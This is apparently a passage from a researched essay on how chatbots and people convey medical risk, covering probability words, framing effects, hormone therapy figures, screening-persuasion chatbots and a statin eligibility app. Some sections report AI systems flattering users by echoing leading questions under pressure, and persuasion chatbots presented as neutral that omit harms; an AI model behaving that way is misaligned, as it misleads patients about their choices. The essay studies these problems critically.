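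Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions, such as "likely" and "almost certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and came close to most of the human averages, though their numbers tended to be higher. The largest difference was on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The list did not include "rare" or "common", and the questions were not medical. Agreeing with ordinary people would not help a chatbot interpret a leaflet's labels, because people misread them by more than the chatbots did.

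### Good with chances, poor with doubt

A health app might calculate that a patient has an 8% chance of cancer and leave a language model to put that number into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models do this. They gave each model 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a cancer or a severe drug reaction. They asked it to describe how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

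A model is well calibrated in this sense if it uses stronger words for higher numbers. The researchers checked how often each model broke its own ordering, for instance by calling a 65% chance "unlikely" and a 35% chance "likely". They scored each model out of 1 and also took off points for words it never used.

GPT-5.4, the most advanced model in the test, scored 0.96 for likelihood. It always used the same word for the same chance, and its choices were close to those that experts recommend. The other eight were mostly small models, and none scored above 0.78. But for uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the estimate was shaky or firm. Telling them the chance and the strength of the evidence, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not improve the scores.

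The uncertainty score is unnecessarily harsh because it penalises a model for avoiding extreme words out of caution. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. The test also made models choose from a fixed list, which a chatbot doesn't have to do.

This weakness would matter a lot for breast screening. A model like GPT-5.4 could probably find a suitable word for a chance of 15 in 1,000, but a woman also needs to know that the overdiagnosis figure is much less certain than the false alarm rate. If a chatbot called both figures "somewhat certain", she would miss the difference. Giving a range for each figure avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to choose a word.

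### A model that knows and a user who doesn't find out

Even an accurate model may not help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each person read descriptions of one or two patients with symptoms and decided what might be wrong and what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

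When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing care than people without a chatbot, who had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

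When real people used the chatbots, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out important details. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and in seven of these the user added more later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking out the correct ones. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

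This trial was about symptoms, not prevention, so its percentages don't apply to screening. People may find it easier to give their age and smoking history than to describe a strange headache. But someone with a headache knows to mention it, while someone who asks about mammograms may not realise that their family history or fear of surgery affects the answer. A failure would also be harder to notice, since people seldom find out that they made a bad choice about prevention.

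Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results barely predicted which cases real people would find hard. Studies that test chatbots only on questions written by researchers or other models may therefore overstate how useful chatbots are.

### What newer models have changed

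Rebitschek and colleagues tested models from 2024, as did Bean and colleagues. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones. Both teams expected newer models to know more, but doubted that more knowledge alone would fix the problems they found.

The best evidence that chatbots' advice on preventive care is improving comes from *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026), which asked models about all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force in 2025 and again in mid-2026. The best model's advice agreed with the Task Force 67% of the time in 2025 and 88% in 2026. The worst model improved only from 45% to 50%, so the choice of chatbot still matters a lot. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the best result to 96%.

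Most of the disagreements arose because models avoided a definite answer. That is unhelpful when the Task Force strongly recommends a test, but it may be right when the choice depends on the person's values. Eight of the 142 recommendations leave the decision to the doctor's judgment and the patient's preferences, and in another 58 the Task Force says there isn't enough evidence to judge. A model can also agree with the Task Force without giving any numbers. Another language model wrote the questions, and each question included the facts that determined which recommendation applied, such as the person's age and sex. Real people who type only seven words would probably get less suitable advice.

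Newer models are not always safer either. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria. The share of high-risk answers rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked newer models harder questions, which could explain some of the rise. The conversations covered health in general, so they don't show whether advice on screening got worse.

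Several of the older findings still lack a follow-up:

| Question | Models in the older test | Test on newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the advice match official recommendations on prevention? | 28 models, 2025 | Yes, in mid-2026; the best model improved from 67% to 88% |
| Do models understand words such as "likely" as people do? | Four chatbots, March 2025 | Yes, up to GPT-5.5; mostly close to people's averages |
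| Do they explain "rare" and "common" as medicine labels use them? | The same four chatbots | No |
| Do they refuse to give a number, especially to anxious people? | The same four chatbots | No |
| Do the public's own questions about screening get balanced answers with numbers? | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, 2024 | No |
| Do people make better health decisions with a chatbot than without one? | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, 2024 | No, for either symptoms or screening |

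None of the tests that name their models included the strongest ones available in December 2026. Those models may well give numbers more readily and bring up overdiagnosis without prompting. This would not be hard to check, since the second study by Rebitschek and colleagues needed 300 people for about five minutes each.

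## Framing: how wording moves patients and models

A chatbot can give a patient correct numbers and still sway the decision by how it words them. A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by wording when the facts are the same. Psychologists demonstrated it in patients and doctors more than forty years ago. Researchers have since found that language models also respond to wording, and may reach a different conclusion when a question is worded to favor the opposite answer.

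### Ninety alive or ten dead

In the best-known medical experiment on framing, McNeil and colleagues (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Some read how many of 100 people would be alive at each point in time, and others read how many would have died.

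| Of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiotherapy: alive | Radiotherapy: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery is more dangerous than radiotherapy at first but gives a better chance of living five years, so the choice depends on a person's values. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that the choice also depended on wording, with 18% of those who read the survival figures choosing radiotherapy, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. At least 26 of every 100 people would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other version. The wording affected experienced doctors as much as patients.

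Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, react more strongly to losses, and notice differences less the further outcomes are from that point. Cutting immediate deaths from 10 to zero therefore feels like a bigger change than raising the number of survivors from 90 to 100. Both wordings are accurate, so a doctor can't say that only one group's choice shows what people really want.

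Later research suggests that part of the effect came from people misunderstanding the mortality figures. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, gave the original problem to 150 Italian students. Surgery was chosen by 81.3% of those who read the survival figures and 20.0% of those who read the mortality figures. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect too. But several students had added the mortality figures together, getting 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. The figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths by the end of the first year already include the first 10.

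Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality version to say that 10 people die during surgery, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. Among students who read the clearer wording, 71.1% of those given mortality figures chose surgery, compared with 73.3% of those given survival figures. With only 45 students in each group, the true gap could still be as large as about 20 percentage points. The misunderstanding was common in a further study, where 52% of people who read the original mortality version thought its numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who read the clearer one.

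Framing effects also appear in problems without this flaw. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and more of them gambled. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists four replications, all successful.

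Critics have pointed out that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the problem and found that such omissions explained only part of the effect. DeKay repeated the work in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026). According to FORRT, this larger study had 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between fully described options, and confirmed the earlier results.

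The most relevant review for health decisions is *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025). In it, Ancker, Benda and colleagues rate the evidence for two framing effects as strong. People are more likely to choose a therapy when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die, and more willing to accept a treatment when they read that 90% avoid side effects than when they read that 10% have them. Each rating is based on only three findings, and one study of a vaccine found no effect on intentions. The review includes only one result on what people went on to do, which Ancker, Benda and colleagues rate as insufficient evidence.

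Doctors may frame choices without meaning to. In *Implicit Framing in Obstetric Counseling Notes*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the wording of counselling in notes on women who had previously had a caesarean. They tried to include only women who could have chosen either a vaginal birth or another caesarean. Language about risk took up a larger share of the counselling in the notes of women who had another caesarean. The doctors may have steered these women towards surgery, or may have been recording the reasons for a choice the women had already made.

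### Hormone therapy: 26% more, or eight in 10,000

Hormone therapy at menopause relieves hot flushes, and doctors once widely prescribed it to prevent disease as well. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, stopped its trial of combined oestrogen and progestin after about five years because the harms outweighed the benefits. Newspapers reported that the pills raised the risk of breast cancer by 26%. In absolute terms, that was eight more cases a year for every 10,000 women.

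| Of 10,000 women in one year | Placebo | Hormones | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 38 | 26% more | 8 more |
| Broken hip | 15 | 10 | 34% fewer | 5 fewer |
| Bowel cancer | 16 | 10 | 37% fewer | 6 fewer |

The relative figures come from the trial's statistical model, so they differ slightly from what simple division gives. The trial also found about eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and seven more cases of heart disease per 10,000 women a year. Over five years, the extra breast cancers would come to about 4 per 1,000 women.

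Two advisers could use this table to give opposite impressions. One might write that hormones cut hip fractures by 34% and cause eight extra breast cancers among 10,000 women. The other might write that they raise breast cancer by 26% and prevent five hip fractures among 10,000 women. Both are true, but each makes the outcome given as a percentage sound large and the other small. This is called mismatched framing. Health information that does this usually gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones.

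The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave an example in November 2025, when it announced that it would remove the prominent boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone therapy. It kept the boxed warning about womb cancer on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. The agency said that women who start hormones within ten years of menopause may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by up to 50%, Alzheimer's disease by 35% and fractures by 50% to 60%. These are relative figures. If 20 of 10,000 women would otherwise have a heart attack in a given year, even the full 50% cut would mean 10 fewer heart attacks, a difference similar in size to the eight extra breast cancers in the 2002 trial.

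Supporters of the change argue that women in that trial were 63 on average, older than most women who start hormones, and that the warnings scared away younger women who could have benefited. Critics object that the heart and dementia figures come largely from observational studies, in which women who take hormones may already be healthier. Among women aged 65 and over in the Women's Health Initiative, combined hormones led to about 23 more cases of probable dementia per 10,000 a year. The two sides are partly describing women of different ages, so a chatbot would need to ask a woman's age before giving her either set of numbers.

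It would also need to ask whether she still has a womb, because women who have had theirs removed can take oestrogen alone. Over about 20 years of follow-up, oestrogen alone led to roughly seven fewer breast cancers per 10,000 women a year, while the combined pills led to nine more.

### The same harm in two formats

A telephone survey five years before the trial stopped tested how the format of such numbers affects advice. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, asked 952 adults in Michigan to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease and could greatly reduce her risk by taking a daily medicine. Given only this description, 66.8% would have recommended the medicine.

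Interviewers then told people, in random order, that the medicine also raised the risk of breast cancer and lowered the risk of heart disease. Some heard that it would "double" the friend's risk of breast cancer, and others heard that the risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. They also heard that the risk of heart disease would fall either by more than half or from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. The approximate shares below come from the comparisons that Hembroff and colleagues describe.

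| What people had heard | Would recommend the medicine |
|---|---|
| Bone benefit only | 67% |
| Plus breast cancer harm, in relative terms | Under 22% |
| Plus harm and heart benefit, both relative | About 22% |
| Plus harm and heart benefit, both absolute | About 45% |
| Plus harm in absolute terms and heart benefit in relative terms | Nearly 67% |

People who heard only that the risk would "double" had to guess how common breast cancer was, and many probably guessed far too high. The last row shows mismatched framing, which produced more support for the medicine than either consistent format.

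Not everyone weighed the outcomes well, even with absolute figures. For every 10,000 women, the medicine would prevent 30 cases of heart disease and cause one case of breast cancer. Anyone who thinks breast cancer is less than 30 times as bad as heart disease should have liked the medicine more after hearing both facts, yet support fell from 67% to about 45%. People had to remember the numbers over the phone, and a change from "1 in 200" to "1 in 500" is easy to mistake for a rising risk when the risk is falling. They were also advising a friend, and might have chosen differently for themselves.

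### Opposite questions, the same trials

A patient can also frame the question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested how this affects language models, using 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments. One question in each pair leaned towards the treatment, such as "Does X work for Y?", and the other leaned against it, such as "Does X not work for Y?" The researchers gave each of eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same clinical trial summaries for both questions, so only the wording differed.

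A ninth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it implied that the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it, made no difference or had an uncertain effect. Two answers agreed if they fell into the same category. A model's answers agreed 76.2% of the time when it answered the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it answered one positive and one negative question.

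| Type of question | Positive question asked twice | Positive and negative questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Conversations of four messages | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Two basic questions in plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

The model gave conflicting answers to 280 of 1,000 pairs of positively and negatively worded questions. When the two questions in a pair were identical, it still gave conflicting answers to 238 of 1,000. The change of wording therefore accounts for about 42 of the 280 conflicts. For someone asking a single question, the model's ordinary inconsistency is a bigger problem than framing.

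The four-message conversations added pressure. The simulated user asked how effective the treatment was, mentioned a friend and online testimonials in its favor, asked the model to confirm that they should therefore get it and that it was safe, and finally thanked the model for recommending it. In the negative version, the friend and the testimonials were against the treatment, and the user decided to avoid it. The gap generally widened as the conversations continued, though GPT-5.1 and one of the smaller medical models seemed to be exceptions.

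One template matches the situation of many patients: "I need to decide quickly. Is X a good choice for Y?" In the negative version, the question was whether X was a bad choice. Framing significantly reduced agreement for every template, including this one, but the largest effect came from asking how "effective" or "ineffective" a treatment was. Yun and colleagues didn't also ask this question without its first sentence, so we can't tell from their experiment whether saying you're in a hurry makes a model easier to sway.

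The measure has other limits. Gemini got only 66.7% of answers right on a harder test of a similar task, and the researchers did not systematically check its judgments against human ones. Its mistakes probably made agreement look lower in both conditions. A pair also counted as conflicting if one answer was "higher" and the other "uncertain", which is much less serious than a reversal. The researchers never asked a negative question twice, so some of the drop may have occurred because negative questions produce more variable answers.

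The agreement rates also don't show whether models moved towards the user's view. The widening gap under pressure is consistent with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users too readily, but Yun and colleagues didn't measure it directly. They cite more direct evidence from 2025 that leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time. Stronger models released since then may do better.

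### A worried question and an agreeable answer

Suppose a woman of 52 has bad hot flushes and has read that hormones raise the risk of breast cancer by 26%. She asks a chatbot, "Hormone therapy is dangerous, isn't it?" A model inclined to agree with her might begin with cancer, strokes and clots, describe each as a loss, and mention relief from hot flushes only at the end. The harms now seem larger to her. She replies that she had better avoid hormones, and the model agrees.

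She may take this as a second opinion, although the chatbot has mostly repeated her own worry in more detail. Her twin sister, with the same health and values, has read about the FDA's decision and asks, "Hormone therapy is safe these days, isn't it?" She could get the opposite advice. If the rates from the four-message conversations applied to 1,000 such pairs of sisters, about 293 pairs would get conflicting conclusions. About 216 of those pairs would have got them anyway, and the other 77 would get them because the sisters' questions leaned in different directions.

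Even when both sisters get the same conclusion, the chatbot's wording could sway them, as the survival and mortality figures swayed McNeil's patients. Yun and colleagues did not show the models' answers to patients, so we can't tell from their experiment how large the two effects are together. Anxious people may also get less information to correct their impressions, since the chatbots in the earlier study of "rare" and "common" left out the numbers more often when a question sounded anxious.

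### What might help

Stating both frames, for example "90 of 100 people survive the operation and 10 die", saves the patient from working out the missing number, and an icon array can show both at a glance. But DeKay's experiments found that framing still has some effect when the descriptions are complete. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures were more likely to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality, and so were people who saw only survival. Stating both frames therefore does not necessarily lead to choices halfway between the two. One of the numbers also has to come first, and the tamoxifen studies found that order can matter.

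A chatbot could also restate a leading question neutrally before answering it. "Hormone therapy is dangerous, isn't it?" would become "What are the benefits and harms of hormone therapy for a 52-year-old with hot flushes, compared with not taking it?" Yun and colleagues did not test this, but if both questions in a pair became the same neutral question, agreement would probably rise from the 72% they found to about 76%, their rate for repeated questions. The model's answers would still contradict each other nearly a quarter of the time by this measure. To catch these contradictions, the chatbot could answer the question several times and tell the patient if its conclusions differ.

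Restating the question also carries a risk. A woman who asks whether hormones are dangerous may have watched her mother die of breast cancer, and a neutral question would leave that out. The chatbot should ask about her worry and treat it as information about her values, not as evidence about the drug.

Fixed number formats have the most experimental support. Macchi and Zulato removed most of the framing effect by listing deaths so that readers could add them up. In the Michigan survey, absolute figures doubled support for the medicine compared with relative ones. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would choose consistently if they always translated outcomes into one common frame, such as survival. But consistent choices can still be biased. If every hospital gave only survival figures, patients everywhere would lean towards surgery.

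A fixed format also does not control the conclusion a model draws from the numbers. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, answers to opposite questions had nearly as many references and figures in common as answers to the same question repeated. A developer who checked only that the right numbers appeared could therefore miss a change in the advice.

A fixed format for hormone therapy would need to use the same units for benefits and harms, and could give both frames for the outcome that worries the patient most:

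"Of 10,000 women who take combined hormone pills, about 38 get breast cancer in a year and 9,962 don't. Of 10,000 women who don't take them, about 30 get it and 9,970 don't. About 10 of the women who take the pills break a hip, compared with about 15 of those who don't."

These are the 2002 figures, so a woman of 52 would need numbers for her own age, including the risks of strokes and clots. She would also need to know how well the pills relieve hot flushes, since that is why she is considering them.

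## When a machine persuades or approves: bowel screening chatbots and a statin app

A chatbot that repeats a worried woman's fears back to her may sway her even if nobody intended it. Some researchers deliberately build chatbots to persuade people, usually to have a test or vaccine that official bodies recommend. Other software decides whether a person may buy a drug without seeing a doctor. Software can persuade someone or approve them for a drug without finding out what they want.

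### Four ways to spend three minutes

Nearly a third of Americans aged 50 to 75 are behind on bowel cancer screening. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, tested whether AI could persuade more people to have it. Their analysis covers 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened, or weren't sure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

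- a short story about a cat and a dog in a storm, which served as the no-message control
- an expert-written page for patients from the medical journal *JAMA*
- a single message that the language model GPT-4.1 wrote for that person
- a conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people voice their own reasons for change

Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task. Before and after it, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test within a year, and how likely to have a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The average ratings at the start were 32 for the stool test and 31 for the colonoscopy.

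| | No message | Expert page | One AI message | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rise in stool test intention, compared with no message | – | 7.5 points | 12.9 points | 13.8 points |
| Extra rise in colonoscopy intention, compared with no message | – | 5.3 points | 5.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Average time spent | 3 min 44 s | 3 min 37 s | 3 min 33 s | 6 min 33 s |

Judging from the published figures, the control group's ratings changed by less than a point. Both AI formats did 5 to 6 points better than the expert page on the stool test, but no better on colonoscopy. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI persuades best when a test is unfamiliar or easy, and that many people had already made up their minds about colonoscopy.

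The chatbot took three minutes longer than the single message, with no clear benefit. On the stool test, the true difference could range from about 4 points in favour of the message to 6 points in favour of the chatbot.

The expert page explains the official recommendation, while the researchers told GPT-4.1 to write persuasive messages and gave it details about each reader. A human copywriter with the same instructions might also have beaten the page, so the trial doesn't show that AI writes better than people.

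### What the readers learned about harm

According to the *JAMA* page, the harms of bowel screening come mainly from colonoscopy, and serious ones such as bleeding and infection are uncommon. The page gives no figures for benefits or harms. When GPT-4.1 wrote the single messages, it had the text of this page and an instruction not to give false information.

One published example is for a 48-year-old conservative man. It mentions bleeding and infection, but under a heading saying the benefits "far outweigh" the risks. It leaves out false alarms. It has a passage on "conservative values" and ends by telling him that his community and loved ones are counting on him.

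In the published example conversation, the participant says that screening "wouldn't harm me". The chatbot repeats this approvingly and never mentions bleeding, infection or false alarms. It describes the bowel preparation and sedation and gives the lifetime risk of bowel cancer (about 1 in 23 for men and 1 in 25 for women), but it does not say how much screening lowers that risk.

These are only two examples, and the researchers did not report how often harms came up overall. On a scale from 0 to 3, the single messages averaged 2.5 for appeals to family responsibility and about 1 for statistics on screening. The chatbot taught facts in 65% of its turns but made a person's values explicit in only 4%.

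Two clinicians reviewed a total of 100 AI messages and chatbot replies and judged all of them accurate and appropriate. But an accurate text can still leave out what a reader needs. The researchers told chatbot users they would talk to a "neutral, non-judgmental AI", although its instructions were to "effectively persuade" them. People who expect a neutral adviser have less reason to ask what it has left out.

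Compared with the expert page, the AI formats raised people's comfort about discussing screening with a doctor by about 6 or 7 points out of 100, an effect that people on every side of this debate should welcome. Although intentions to get screened also rose among people who used the AI formats, their worries seem to have stayed the same. They rated 13 possible reasons for hesitating as no less important than the control group did.

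### From intending to doing

The bowel trial ended as soon as people gave their second ratings, so nobody knows whether more of them had a test. Sehgal and colleagues cite an English study in which 80% of 922 people who intended to have a similar bowel examination attended. That figure is probably too hopeful a guide here, because even after talking to the chatbot, people rated their chance of having a stool test at about 48 out of 100 on average.

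The researchers also estimate what a single AI message might do for 10,000 reluctant people. If, without the message, 20% would come to think they were more likely than not to get screened, the message would add about 3,200 people to that group. But in the trial's control group, only about 3% of reluctant people came to think this about colonoscopy. Starting from 3%, the same odds ratio of 4.4 adds roughly 900 people, and many of those might never book the test.

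*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed people for longer. It recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children were old enough for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. HPV causes cervical and some other cancers. Some parents read nothing, some read their government's material on the vaccine, and the rest talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for holding back.

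The government material raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with reading nothing. A chatbot writing in its usual style raised it by 0.48, and one that kept to short, conversational replies raised it by 0.33. After 45 days, the government material still had a modest effect, but parents who had talked to either chatbot were no more inclined to vaccinate than those who had read nothing. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who read nothing, though they had only 45 days to book one.

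More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. About 262 of the 324 parents in each gave a rating straight afterwards, compared with 290 of the 324 who were given nothing to read. A health service that replaced its leaflet with a chatbot might lose some of the people it most wanted to reach.

Longer contact may work better. Sehgal and colleagues cite a two-week programme in schools, in which a chatbot for parents tripled the share of children who had the HPV vaccine or an appointment for it, compared with no programme. But neither trial found a benefit from a conversation of a few minutes that would justify leaving out the harms.

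### The app that approves a statin

Five attempts to win US approval for a nonprescription statin have failed, mainly because the companies couldn't show that shoppers would correctly judge whether the drug suited them. AstraZeneca, which sells rosuvastatin as Crestor, has tried to solve this with a web app. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* describes TACTiC, a study of the app. AstraZeneca funded the study, and the clinic's researchers led it.

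People enter their age, medical history, medicines, cholesterol and blood pressure. The app calculates their ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and gives one of three answers: "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use". Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* gives the rules from an earlier study with 500 people. The app turned someone away if:

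- their risk was below 5% or above 20%
- their risk was between 5% and 7.5% and they had no other factor that raised it
- they had a medical reason to avoid rosuvastatin

TACTiC relied on the same 2018 guideline, so its cut-offs were probably similar. People who needed a stronger dose had to see a doctor.

Of the 12,624 people who completed the assessment, 10,332 (82%) got "Do not use". The study enrolled 1,196 of the others. A clinician interviewed each by video or phone, without seeing their answers to the app, and judged from verified test results whether they qualified. The app and the clinician agreed in 90.7% of cases. Participants then bought their own pills, 5 mg a day, and answered the app's questions again before each reorder. After six months, their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 35.5% on average, and by the end 98.1% had used the drug in a way a clinician considered correct.

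Those are good results for safety, but a high agreement rate can be misleading when most people are turned away. In the earlier study, the app and the clinicians agreed on 481 of 500 people, or 96%, but 458 of those were people they both turned away. The app approved 26 people, 23 of them correctly. The other three should not have been approved on the correct information, though Cleveland Clinic reports that all three would have benefited from treatment. The app also wrongly refused 14 people. In that study the clinicians used the same app with verified data, so agreement showed that people could enter their details correctly, but not that the cut-offs were right.

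TACTiC had no comparison group, according to AstraZeneca's public record of the study, *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*. Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024) reports that 7.1% of participants stopped taking the drug because of side effects or other medical problems. Without a placebo group, nobody can tell how many of these problems the statin caused. All participants could read English and use the internet, and only 4% had limited literacy.

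The app also uses the old Pooled Cohort Equations, which overstate people's risk. If it switched to PREVENT but kept the 5% cut-off, it would turn away people with a risk of 3% to 5%, some of whom might want a statin under the latest guideline.

The FDA has rules for approving such an app, but there is no sign yet that it has approved this one. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) created a route for drugs that people can buy without a prescription once they meet an extra condition, such as passing an app's questions. Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* explains that a company must first show that an ordinary label would not be enough. Hayes (2025) reports in *Convergence* that FDA officials invited companies to discuss applications in October 2025. Crestor's April 2026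 US label, AstraZeneca's *CRESTOR (rosuvastatin) tablets, for oral use* (2026), is still a prescription label. The FDA does not usually disclose pending applications, so one for the low dose and the app could be under review.

### Qualifying for a drug and wanting it

Suppose the app tells two people "OK to use", and a statin would help about 15 in 1,000 people like them over ten years. One would take a daily pill if it helped at least 10 in 1,000, but the other hates pills and would want it to help at least 30. The app is right that both are eligible, but only the first has reason to buy the drug.

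Participants in TACTiC paid for their own pills, which suggests that most wanted the drug. But they had answered advertisements for a study about heart health, and people who only want to know whether they need a statin could easily take "OK to use" as advice to start one. The study's main results also have no category for people who qualify, understand the benefit and decline.

Healio quotes the lead researcher, cardiologist Steven Nissen, as saying the app is "not designed to replace patients seeing doctors". He has in mind people in rural areas with few doctors nearby, who are also the least likely to have anyone else to talk the decision over with. After approving someone, the app could show them the benefit and side effects per 1,000 people, then ask whether they want the drug, with "no" as prominent as "yes".

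### Persuade, recommend or inform

People who favour persuasion point first to avoidable deaths. The bowel trial's researchers cite the more than 52,000 bowel cancer deaths projected in the United States for 2025, and Nissen notes that fewer than half of eligible people take a statin. In their view, most people who put off a test have not weighed it and decided against it. The person in the sample conversation had been advised by a doctor to get screened but "never got around to it". A message that gets such a person to act helps them do what they would probably choose anyway.

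Others would recommend an option, give their reasons and make it easy to decline. They see advice as part of what patients come for, and advice mattered most to half the patients interviewed about lung screening. An adviser who knows the evidence well but won't give an opinion leaves the patient to do the hardest part of the decision alone. A patient who hears the adviser's reasons can see where they disagree.

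People who think an adviser should inform patients but not recommend a choice reply that the patient lives with the outcome and is the only one who knows how much each part of it matters. The designers of the tamoxifen aid took this view. Even a mild recommendation can be hard to refuse when it comes from a doctor, or from a chatbot that seems to know everything.

Bowel screening is a good test for all three. The US Preventive Services Task Force is highly certain that it brings a substantial net benefit between the ages of 50 and 75, and estimates from models that regular screening prevents roughly 25 deaths from bowel cancer per 1,000 people. Serious harm is much less common than with many treatments, so nearly everyone who weighed the benefits and harms would accept some form of screening. Persuasion would therefore lead few people to a choice they'd regret. But a plain recommendation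 could achieve the same result without hiding the risk of bleeding or claiming to be neutral. Information alone seems too little for someone who asks, "Should I have this done?"

The case for persuading people to get screened still has limits. The Task Force rates the benefit as moderate for people aged 45 to 49 and small for those aged 76 to 85 who have been screened before. It doesn't prefer one test over another. A stool test is easy but needs repeating every year or every three years. A colonoscopy requires laxatives and usually a day off, but if the result is normal, it doesn't need repeating for ten years. An adviser can reasonably recommend screening and leave the choice of test to the patient.

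The benefits and harms of a statin are much more closely balanced for someone with a ten-year risk of 4%, because the drug causes about as many diabetes diagnoses as it prevents heart attacks and strokes. A persuasive message would get many people to take a pill that their own values weigh against, and a flat recommendation would do the same to a lesser degree. The case for informing people is stronger here, though an adviser can still help by making the advice conditional: "If a daily pill wouldn't bother you, this is probably worth taking. If it would, you have good reason to say no."

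So the strength of the advice should depend on how many informed people would make the same choice. People who favour persuasion could accept that principle and still disagree about which choices are clear, and someone has to decide which ones are.

### When the label itself is in dispute

In January 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shortened the list of vaccines it recommends for all children. It moved several others, including those against flu and rotavirus, to "shared clinical decision-making". The CDC expects doctors to give routinely recommended vaccines unless there is a medical reason not to. Under shared clinical decision-making, the doctor and family decide case by case, with no default.

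The government argued publicly that the United States should align its vaccine schedule with that of Denmark, another successful industrialised country. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented the change as a way to strengthen informed consent and rebuild trust. The argument has some merit. If healthy children in rich countries seldom die of an infection, parents might reasonably differ on whether to vaccinate against it, and a country that leaves a vaccine off its routine list is not necessarily reckless.

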